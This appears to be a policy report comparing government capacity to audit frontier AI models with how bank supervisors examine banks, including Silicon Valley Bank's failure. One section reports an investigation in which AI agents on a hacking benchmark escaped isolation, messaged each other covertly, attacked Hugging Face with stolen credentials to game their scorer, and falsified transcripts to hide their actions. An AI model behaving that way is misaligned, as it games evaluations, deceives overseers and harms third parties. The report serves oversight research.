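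Whether six usable answers justify holding back a release depends on what an attacker could find elsewhere, how well the filter works, and what benefits people would miss during the delay. A regulator can pay a contractor to describe these considerations, but how to weigh them is not a scientific question, so an official who answers to the public has to make that decision.

Good evaluators also do not help if decision-makers ignore them. In 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But its evaluations apparently had little influence on the outcome, which emerged from a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the government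 or at the companies was legally required to listen to CAISI.

### Computing power, secret tests and secure rooms

Some of the necessary tools are cheap. METR has made Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of tests in the cloud, available to anyone, and at least one government unit uses it. The computing power that the software uses is expensive. An auditor who tests a model on the developer's machines can avoid most of that cost, but then the developer controls the speed of the work and may be able to see every test question.

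Logging is a problem when an auditor wants to keep a test suite secret. Developers could train on the logged questions deliberately, or include them by accident when they reuse logs as training data. An auditor can require the developer not to keep the logs, or run the test on machines whose data the developer cannot read. If neither is possible, the auditor should treat every question as used once the developer's model has seen it. A suite of 1,000 questions would then last for only five audits of 200 questions each before the chemists had to write more.

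Auditors can still use old questions to detect whether a model learned them in training. A model that correctly answers 90 per cent of the old questions but 60 per cent of new ones of the same difficulty probably did. The auditor needs a statistician to check that the two sets are equally difficult, because a difference in difficulty could also cause the gap.

Some tests also require secure rooms and staff with security clearances. The people best placed to write questions about nerve agents may have learned the subject in a government programme, and their questions could reveal secrets. A cleared team can work on a computer with no outside connection and report only a conclusion, but few people can then check the team's work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows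 risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. It would make more sense to use cleared staff for weapons tests and leave audits of products such as the bank's assistant to people who can publish their findings.

The UK AI Security Institute has close links with the country's security agencies, which should make this kind of work easier. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. In the United States, some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, such as the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

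### What governments spend

The British institute is much larger than its American counterpart. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer puts the American centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer also says the British institute has almost six times as much money, which comes to just under $90 million, and more than three times the staff. The British institute therefore has up to twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on pay or computing power.

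The British technology ministry, DSIT, states in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and calls it the world's leading government capability in this field. A ministry can be expected to praise its own institute, but OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found.

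Neither report lists any from the American centre. This is weak evidence about the centre's skill, because the companies chose what to include and the centre had earlier found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety at the time was Paul Christiano, whose warning about models that cheat for rewards appears in the discussion of training.

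Money limits what such people can do. Congress directed "up to" $10 million to the centre in fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*, so the centre may receive less. If an experienced engineer cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, the full $10 million would cover 25 engineers and leave nothing for computing power. A bill before the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need.

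The centre also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports of the order. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders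 needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still had no permanent head, so the director of its parent institute was also running it. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings. Others think closer contact could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since Transformer's account of the export controls suggests that the centre's distance from the White House did little to help its findings reach decision-makers. But now that the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders cannot tell if someone changes a finding.

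The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than either institute, but it appears to rely on outsiders for some of its technical work. Founders Pledge, an organisation that directs donations to charities, claims that the Office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards in its mandate and that nonprofits have stepped in to help. Founders Pledge raises money to fill this gap, so it has a reason to describe the gap as large. Its grants include $500,000 for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, to develop tests of manipulation for a consortium that serves the Office, and $200,000 for Apart Research to run a six-month task force on the same subject. METR also gives the Office technical assistance.

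Outside contractors can do this kind of work well. Founders Pledge says that FAR.AI found Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when asked directly. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. But the Office's own staff will have to judge whether a provider's objections to such a test are sound, and the Commission will have to decide whether to restrict the model. A regulator that relies on donor-funded tests could also lose them if the donor's priorities change.

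### Competition for a small number of people

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House hearing in July that governments struggle to hire testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants skilled people to join government for "tours of duty". Experience of building models soon goes out of date, and short appointments would give a regulator people who had done it recently. But some officials would be assessing companies they hoped to work for within a year or two.

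The removal of Burns illustrates a related problem. Many of the people who know how to examine a frontier model learned to do so at a company that makes them. A government that refuses to hire these people loses much of the available talent, but hiring them without regard to their past employment invites doubts about its findings. Barring new officials from decisions about their former employers for a fixed period would address some of those doubts, although a centre with a few dozen employees might then have nobody left to examine a particular company.

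Nonprofits compete for the same people. METR is funded by donations and does not take payment from developers for its assessments. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that METR received about $17 million of a larger grant for work with the research organisation RAND. That award was more than Congress gives the American centre in a year. METR has since hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes and made some contractors permanent employees.

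METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This protects its independence but limits its funding, because those employees include many wealthy people who care about the subject. It does accept free access and computing credits from the companies. The credits can be worth a great deal, as they were in its largest investigation so far.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

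In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's makers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store from which they could install software.

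Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have been looking for information about the program that would score their work. They had already worked out the expected answers, but believed the program would read the record of their actions to check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the simple way of cheating would have worked.

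Two of the investigators worked for METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, worked for Redwood Research. On 29 July, they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they hid their actions. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, how far the breach extended, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were effective.

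The investigators started their first visit with about 80 transcripts (records of agents' work) and 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day, they also received all 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. Their first draft warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On 5 and 6 August they returned and tested how complete their material was. They took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

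OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, for a third visit on 15 and 16 August. The investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a probable author. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim of at least 95 per cent, because with one message in 100 untraced, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the missing share is about 4.7 per cent.

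The additional material changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts. The agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and had done so in at least 96 transcripts. The cases the investigators found were all small experiments and easy to recognise, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also learned on that visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was part of an agent's name.

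The inquiry took three people six days on OpenAI's premises, or 18 working days in total, plus time for writing and revising. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and published four weeks after the agreement. The transcripts stayed at OpenAI, so the investigators could not fully check some examples they added while writing elsewhere.

The investigators also used about $400,000 of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that did most of the analysis. OpenAI had to remove its filters for hacking-related content before the model could do the work, and it raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of a word). If a regulator investigated ten incidents on this scale in a year and paid for its own credits, it would spend $4 million on credits alone, or 40 per cent of the American centre's annual appropriation.

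Those figures are for a narrow inquiry at a company that cooperated. OpenAI had deactivated the model most involved in the attack, so the investigators could not question it or test what it would have done in other circumstances. A full investigation would also trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and examine whether the developer's fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

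### Whether AI tools can replace scarce experts

If AI agents could do most of an auditor's work, a small public body would need far fewer specialists. The Hugging Face inquiry, which involved 1,300 transcripts, supports part of this claim. Wijk and colleagues say that it would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. If the average transcript contained two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and more than 70 years of full-time work to read them all.

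The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. Other agents followed up the best examples and wrote reports. The results were often unreliable. While preparing an early chart, one agent missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts also made errors of judgement that were harder to detect. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analyst that summarised it did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, since other agents on the message board had approved it. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent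 whose work it was reading. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

Small changes in the instructions could produce very different figures. One search found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches had found about 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer. Someone who understood the subject had to decide which definition suited the question.

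The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. Checking the agents' work was a large task because they wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis. At three minutes a page, a person would need more than 50 hours to read it all, before checking any of it against the transcripts.

Experiments with planted faults had similar results. Bricken and colleagues' AI investigator succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining many investigations raised the rate only to 42 per cent. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time. The combined rate was lower either because the attempts tended to fail for the same reasons or because the correct answer was hard to recognise among the wrong ones. More computing power would not fully solve either problem, and the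 results of *AuditBench* suggest that better tools alone would not either.

METR found a related pattern in the agents that AI companies use internally. The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they did much worse on work that required strategic judgement or an understanding of an opponent. Auditing involves both kinds of work. Finding every transcript that mentions a particular server is easy to check, while working out what a company might have left out of the files is not, and requires understanding an opponent.

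An auditor can at least measure how much an AI tool misses, for example by planting known falsifications in the material. The investigators could check their own search without planting any, because they already knew from other work about falsifications by the agent that had started the message board. The search failed to flag these, so the investigators treated its count of 96 as a minimum.

An auditor can also estimate how many falsified transcripts have been missed by comparing two searches. Suppose one tool finds 60 and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The first tool has found 30 of the second tool's 50, or 60 per cent. If it finds the same share of all falsified transcripts, there are about 100 in total. Together the tools have found 80, so about 20 are still undetected. The calculation assumes that one tool's misses are unrelated to the other's. Two copies of the same model would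 tend to miss the same subtle cases, which would make the overlap larger and the estimate too low. An auditor should therefore use models from different developers.

That is difficult when the material is confidential, because OpenAI would be unlikely to let an auditor send its transcripts to a model on Anthropic's servers. A regulator could instead run an open-weight model on its own secure machines. It would then have to pay for the machines and for engineers to maintain them, and the model might be less capable than the one under investigation. The regulator would also need people who could tell when the two models' reports differed for a good reason, and who had time to check the transcripts to see which was right.

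## How financial supervisors examine banks

Bank supervisors have long worked with the same shortage of people. A large bank produces far more records than any public team could read, and its staff know the business better than the officials who check it. Supervisors have therefore developed ways to choose what to read, test a sample and make the bank correct the problems they find. People who recommend these methods for AI often call them "financial audit", but that phrase covers three jobs done by different people with different powers.

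### Accountants, their inspectors and bank supervisors

External auditors are private accountants whom a bank hires to check its annual accounts. They know accounting rules and how to test records, for instance by tracing a sample of loans to signed contracts. They can usually see any record they ask for, because a bank that refused would risk losing its clean audit opinion and alarming investors. But they cannot make the bank change how it does business, and their opinion covers only whether the accounts present its finances fairly.

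On 24 February 2023 the accounting firm KPMG gave a clean opinion on the accounts of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies. The bank failed 14 days later. A note in its accounts showed that some of its bonds would have sold for about $15 billion less than their value on the balance sheet. Accounting rules allowed the higher value because the bank planned to keep those bonds until they matured. Auditors must warn investors if they have substantial doubt that a company will survive the coming year. KPMG gave no such warning and has defended its work.

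The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other American companies. It inspects an accounting firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. The inspectors, who are experts in auditing, choose some of the firm's audits, read the working papers and check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The board can compel the firm to produce those papers, and can fine it or bar it from auditing listed companies. The board cannot give orders to a bank, and it learns about banks mainly from the auditors' files.

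Supervisors examine the bank itself, and care more about whether it is safe than whether its accounts are correct. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share this job with state agencies. According to Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at every level, evaluate new products before launch and require changes. Neither an external auditor nor the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) can tell a bank to stop a risky line of business.

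### From a quarterly report to a sanction

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how supervisors worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which employed all six authors. Supervisors gave small banks one full examination a year but supervised the largest banks all year. Suppose a large bank's quarterly report shows that its lending on office buildings has grown by 40 per cent in a year.

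The supervisory team also receives daily, weekly and monthly reports, and can ask for any data the bank produces. It pays particular attention to reports written for the bank's directors, because these show what the directors knew when they made a decision. The team gets too much material to study it all closely, so analysts mainly look for changes. Working off-site, they would compare the office lending with the bank's own limits and with lending at similar banks.

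The head of the team then meets the bank's chief executive and directors, while specialists meet the finance chief, business managers, internal auditors and risk staff. They often put the same question to several people, because inconsistent answers can reveal a problem. A typical question is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" If the head of property lending replies that the risk committee approved the growth, but the head of risk cannot remember the committee discussing it, the supervisors have found a discrepancy that they would not have seen in a report.

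If doubts remain, the team can look into the matter informally or open a formal examination. Supervisors often prefer the informal route because it is quicker and more flexible. In a formal examination, the team first sends the bank a letter requesting information and writes an internal memo setting out the questions and tests. Examiners might, for example, read 150 loan files to see whether the bank had up-to-date valuations of the buildings used as collateral. Their colleagues and senior officials review the findings before the team presents them to the bank and sends a written report.

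The team uses the year's findings to rate the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* describes the CAMELS system, named after the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to raise cash quickly) and sensitivity to market risk. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The Federal Reserve rates the parent company separately, and a poor rating can prevent mergers or new branches.

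Supervisors who find outdated valuations can issue a "matter requiring attention", a private written demand to the bank's board with a deadline, or the more urgent "matter requiring immediate attention". For wider problems, they can negotiate a memorandum of understanding, which is also private and may restrict the bank until it fixes them. Formal sanctions include written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines, most of which the Federal Reserve publishes. A bank that breaks a formal order may have to limit its growth or sell assets. Supervisors can go straight to a severe measure if the problem warrants it.

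Bank supervisors seldom take formal action, the only kind of measure they make public. Between January 2011 and November 2014, according to Eisenbach and colleagues, the largest firms under the New York Fed received about 1,340 matters requiring attention, 160 requiring immediate attention, 20 memoranda or similar private agreements, and 20 formal actions. Outsiders could therefore have learned about little more than 1 per cent of these measures. By the end of the period, the firms had resolved about half of the matters requiring attention, after an average of 1.4 years.

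### The size of the teams

In 2014 the New York Fed supervised twelve of the largest and most complex firms, three of which were not banks. A dedicated team of 8 to 21 people, with an average of 12, supervised each firm. An average of nine specialists in particular risks also worked on each one, bringing the typical total to about 20 people. These figures are full-time equivalents based on hours worked and exclude staff from other regulators, such as the OCC.

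Few of these people specialised in models. The New York Fed's risk departments had the equivalent of 262 full-time staff for all the firms it supervised, of whom 27 worked on model risk. Formal examinations of single firms accounted for only about 13 per cent of the work on the largest firms, while regular monitoring and miscellaneous tasks took about 60 per cent.

The Federal Reserve has since decided to employ fewer supervisors. Reuters' *Fed's Bowman plans to cut bank supervision unit by about 30%* reports on an email to staff from Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision. AFP's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025) reports a reduction from around 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026. The cuts affect the division in Washington, so these figures do not measure how far the teams in New York have shrunk. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor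 and Bowman's predecessor, objected that the capacity had taken nearly a decade to build.

### Why supervisors test the bank's own controls

Twenty examiners cannot check all of a large bank's loans themselves. If the bank has two million loans and each file takes half an hour to read, they could read about 72,000 files in a year of doing nothing else, or less than 4 per cent.

The Federal Reserve makes the bank responsible for finding and managing its risks, and concentrates on checking how well the bank does this. For example, if a bank has its own reviewers who grade every large loan, examiners can take 200 loans that the reviewers passed and grade them again. If the examiners disagree about two, they can rely on the reviewers for most of the rest, but if they disagree about 30, they have to check many more loans themselves. Leaving the decisions to the bank also keeps responsibility clear,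 because officials who had chosen the loans would find it awkward to criticise them later.

Supervisors examine some risks directly, especially whether the bank has enough capital and could raise cash in a crisis. In its 2016 annual review, the Federal Reserve assessed the capital plans of 33 firms, and it could restrict dividends at any firm whose plan it rejected. Supervisors also conduct horizontal examinations, in which they examine the same subject at several banks. These comparisons can lead examiners to question an estimate that seemed reasonable on its own, for example if a bank expects half the losses on office loans that five similar banks expect.

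In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's heads of supervision redirected examiners toward material financial risks and away from procedures and documentation that do not threaten a bank's safety (Guynn and Williams, 2026, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*). Supervisors can now issue a matter requiring attention on safety grounds only if they determine that a fault has caused significant harm to the bank's finances or would create "a significant probability of significant harm". For formal enforcement over unsafe practices, both the probability and the harm must be "abnormal", meaning substantially higher than significant. Supervisory teams at large banks must stop conducting horizontal reviews unless a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs.

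The new principles also change how supervisors close a finding. If a bank's internal auditors have satisfactorily confirmed that it has fixed a fault, examiners should rely on that work instead of repeating it. They also should not wait to see whether the fix lasts, which Eisenbach and colleagues had described as a key question. If the fault returns, supervisors can issue a new demand.

There is a good case for stopping examiners from filling their reports with minor faults such as missing signatures, but a weak procedure may be the only visible sign of trouble before a bank loses money. If a bank has never tested its plan for raising emergency cash, examiners may struggle to show that a shortage is significantly probable, because the bank has not yet had one. Under the changes, examiners also rely more on internal auditors, whom the bank employs.

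### Guidance on banks' models

Banks use models for tasks such as pricing loans, predicting losses and detecting money laundering. The routines for checking these models, known as model risk management, are the nearest thing finance has to auditing an AI model. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set out the American approach in a 2011 document, SR 11-7. It divided validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from qualified people who are independent of the model's developers and have enough influence to get the model changed.

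On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, replaced SR 11-7. It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but applies them more narrowly. The definition of a "model" now covers only *complex* quantitative methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, so it excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They want the amount of checking to depend on a model's materiality, which combines its purpose with how much of the bank's business it affects. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, whereas the new guidance lets them decide the timing.

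Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. An examiner who finds that a bank never validates its models would therefore have to show what danger this creates before demanding a change.

A footnote in the regulators' model risk management guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to decide what controls these systems need. Other machine-learning models remain covered. The guidance therefore applies to a bank's credit-scoring model but not to the language model behind its customer-service assistant, even if the assistant can block a customer's card. The regulators plan to request information about AI separately, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management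 Models*. They had not yet done so on 9 July 2026, when the consultancy Charles River Associates published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

The exclusion avoids applying tests designed for numerical forecasts to systems that write text, but it also leaves banks without a common standard. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must resolve many concerns about AI agents themselves. Not all banks had considered the old principles unsuitable. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, wanted regulators to clarify the 2011 guidance but believed it was still an effective foundation as banks adopted AI.

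Britain takes a broader approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its statement SS1/23 in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

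SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI, and its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output. A language model that summarises loan applications could fit that definition, whereas the American definition requires quantitative estimates. A British bank covered by the statement would therefore find it harder to argue that it is not expected to try to validate such a system, although this does not imply that British supervisors have a proven way to do so.

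### A credit-scoring model, step by step

The OCC issued separate guidance in 1997 for examiners of credit-scoring models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators withdrew it along with SR 11-7, so these models now come under the general principles.

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates *p*, the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. The bank earns $400 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $6,000 on one that defaults. Its average profit per loan is 400(1 − *p*) − 6,000*p* dollars, which is zero when *p* is 6.25 per cent. The bank plans to lend to every applicant whose estimated *p* is below that.

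The bank first records the model in its inventory, along with its purpose, data, limits and owner, and decides how material the model is. A model that controls $2 billion of lending needs a thorough review. If the same model only decided who received a leaflet, the bank might just monitor it.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators who did not build the model ask why each input should predict default. The reason is obvious for missed payments, but a postcode that predicts default may be standing in for race, which American law forbids lenders to consider. The validators also check for gaps in the developers' data. Even 200,000 past loans would contain no direct evidence about the kinds of applicants the bank's old rules rejected, and loans made only in years of low unemployment would not show how borrowers fare in a recession. The validators then test the model on a more recent year that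 the developers left out, and compare it with a simpler model. If the simpler one predicts almost as well, the bank may prefer it because staff can explain its decisions to customers.

Outcomes analysis compares the predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3 per cent chance of default, so the bank expected 300 defaults, but 420 occurred. If the borrowers defaulted independently, the total would typically differ from 300 by about 17, so chance alone would not explain the extra 120, but a recession might, because it makes many people default at once.

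The validators next check other groups. Suppose borrowers with a predicted rate of 2 per cent default at 2.8 per cent, and those with a predicted rate of 5 per cent default at 7 per cent. The model then ranks people correctly but underestimates every risk by a factor of 1.4. The bank expected to make $80 on the average loan with a score of 5 per cent, but instead loses $48. It can multiply the scores by 1.4, or stop lending to people who score above about 4.5 per cent. If all the additional defaults came from self-employed borrowers, however, multiplying everyone's score would make the bank turn away good customers, so the developers would need to rebuild the model.

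These outcomes take a year to arrive, so the bank also needs to keep monitoring who is applying. Suppose applicants from a price-comparison website rise from 10 to 30 per cent of the total. Many banks measure such changes with the population stability index. For each group, they multiply the change in its share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then add the results. Here the index is 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.1) − 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift. The model may still be accurate, but the bank tested it on a different mix of applicants.

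Effective challenge determines whether anybody acts on these findings. Suppose the head of lending wants to launch the model before the validators have finished. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators accept that an urgent business need may justify this if the bank adds controls, such as a limit on lending. The validators need the power to insist on that limit, say $20 million, because their expertise will do little good if they can only send a memo to the head of lending, whose bonus may depend on new loans.

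A bank that buys credit scores from another company may not receive the code or the training data. It can still compare the scores with its own customers' defaults, and regulators expect it to learn what it can about the model's design.

A supervisor does little of this work. An examiner would pick the model from the inventory, read the validation report, ask what the bank did about the factor of 1.4, and perhaps repeat one calculation. The bank's validators check the model, its internal auditors check whether validation works, and the examiner relies partly on both. This lets a few officials cover hundreds of models, but they could miss an error that the validators and auditors also missed.

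### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its supervisors had all the powers described here. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021 as technology companies deposited money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds that paid little interest. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent is worth about 80 per cent of its face value when new bonds pay 4 per cent.

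The bank could avoid realising these losses unless it had to sell. But more than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed it on the morning of 10 March.

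Barr led the Federal Reserve's own review, which it published that April. He blamed the bank's directors and managers, but also found that supervisors had noticed many of the problems and done too little about them. In November 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank prepared for a shortage of cash, but continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory. They identified weaknesses in its management of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. In August 2022 they began work on a memorandum of understanding, which was still unfinished when the bank failed seven months later. By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

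One of the bank's own models had shown that rising interest rates would cost the bank more than its internal limits allowed. In April 2022, managers changed the model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits in the bank, which reduced the measured risk without changing the bonds the bank held. Barr's review found little support for the new assumption. Validators exist to check such changes, and a supervisor who learned of this one could have asked why the bank had altered the model when it was over its limit.

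Supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Barr attributed this partly to a change of approach under his predecessor. He was reviewing his own agency and had an interest in that explanation, so it deserves some caution. The dates and the number of open findings are harder to dispute.

Both sides of the argument over the 2026 principles can cite Silicon Valley Bank. A supporter could point out that examiners wrote findings about governance and planning while losses built up in the bank's bonds. Under Guynn and Williams's test, harm is significant if an estimated loss would leave a bank less than well capitalised, even when the loss appears only at market prices. Silicon Valley Bank would have met that test at the end of 2022, because its $15 billion of unrecognised losses nearly equalled its $16 billion of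 equity.

A critic could reply that the same principles require more evidence before supervisors act, and waiting for evidence was part of what went wrong. The bank failed because of the combination of its losses and customer withdrawals. The new test would probably have helped examiners act on the losses sooner. But it would have made the 2021 findings about emergency cash harder to justify, because examiners would have had to argue that a run was significantly probable at a bank whose deposits were still growing.

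### Regulatory capture

Supervisors may also fail to use their powers because they have come to favour the bank. An examiner may hope for a better-paid job there, and Wills considers the risk of undue deference particularly acute when the gap in pay is large. Daily contact with the bank's staff can also make their views start to seem like common sense. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, interviewed New York Fed employees for an internal report on why supervisors had missed the signs of the financial crisis. One told him of seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

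Supervisors also depend on the bank for most of their information, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to notice when supervisors soften a finding. Wills points out that supervisors can instead use their discretion too vigorously and block useful innovations.

The inspectors of auditors face the same temptations. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and some KPMG employees used the lists to improve the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and other misconduct.

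The Federal Reserve uses several measures against capture. The officer in charge of a large firm's supervision must move on after five years, unless special circumstances justify an extension. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, these officers stayed about 2.3 years on average at the largest firms. Frequent moves bring in people who do not share the team's assumptions, but the team also loses knowledge of the bank. A chief executive who stays for ten years might deal with four lead supervisors, each of whom has to learn how the bank works. American law also bars senior examiners, for one year after they leave, from taking a job at a bank they examined.

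The New York Fed also moved its teams out of the banks' offices, partly to make them more independent. Staff supervising the largest firms spent about 90 per cent of their hours at the firm in the previous decade, but only about 55 per cent in 2014. Risk specialists report to the head of their own department as well as to the head of the bank's team, so they have another superior if the lead supervisor grows too friendly with the bank. A committee from across the Federal Reserve approves the ratings of all the largest firms at about the same time, which makes a lenient rating easier to spot.

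Examiners can put disagreements on record. Under the Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institution (LFI) Supervision Operating Manual* (2022), an examiner who believes colleagues are not properly considering a concern documents it, raises it when they review the findings and submits a form. The examiner can also take a serious disagreement to a designated contact in an independent channel. Doing this still takes some courage, but the record helps later investigators find out whether a warning reached the people in charge.

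Eisenbach and colleagues describe these arrangements without judging how well they work. The 2026 principles weaken two other protections. Horizontal reviews can expose a team that is easier on its bank than other teams are, but they now need special approval. When regulators overlap, one can catch the mistakes of another that has been captured, but Guynn and Williams tell Federal Reserve staff to rely as far as possible on the work of a subsidiary's main supervisor, as a 1999 law requires. They also encourage banks to report any failure to follow the new principles. Banks can therefore complain about an examiner who demands too much, but most demands are confidential, so the public is unlikely to learn when an examiner demands too little.

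## How far financial expertise carries over to frontier AI

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could demand almost any record and still acted too late. Peter Wills, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, nevertheless thinks governments should supervise frontier AI developers much as they supervise banks. Under his proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the company accepted supervision. Officials would begin by collecting regular reports and sharing good safety practices among developers. If they later found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

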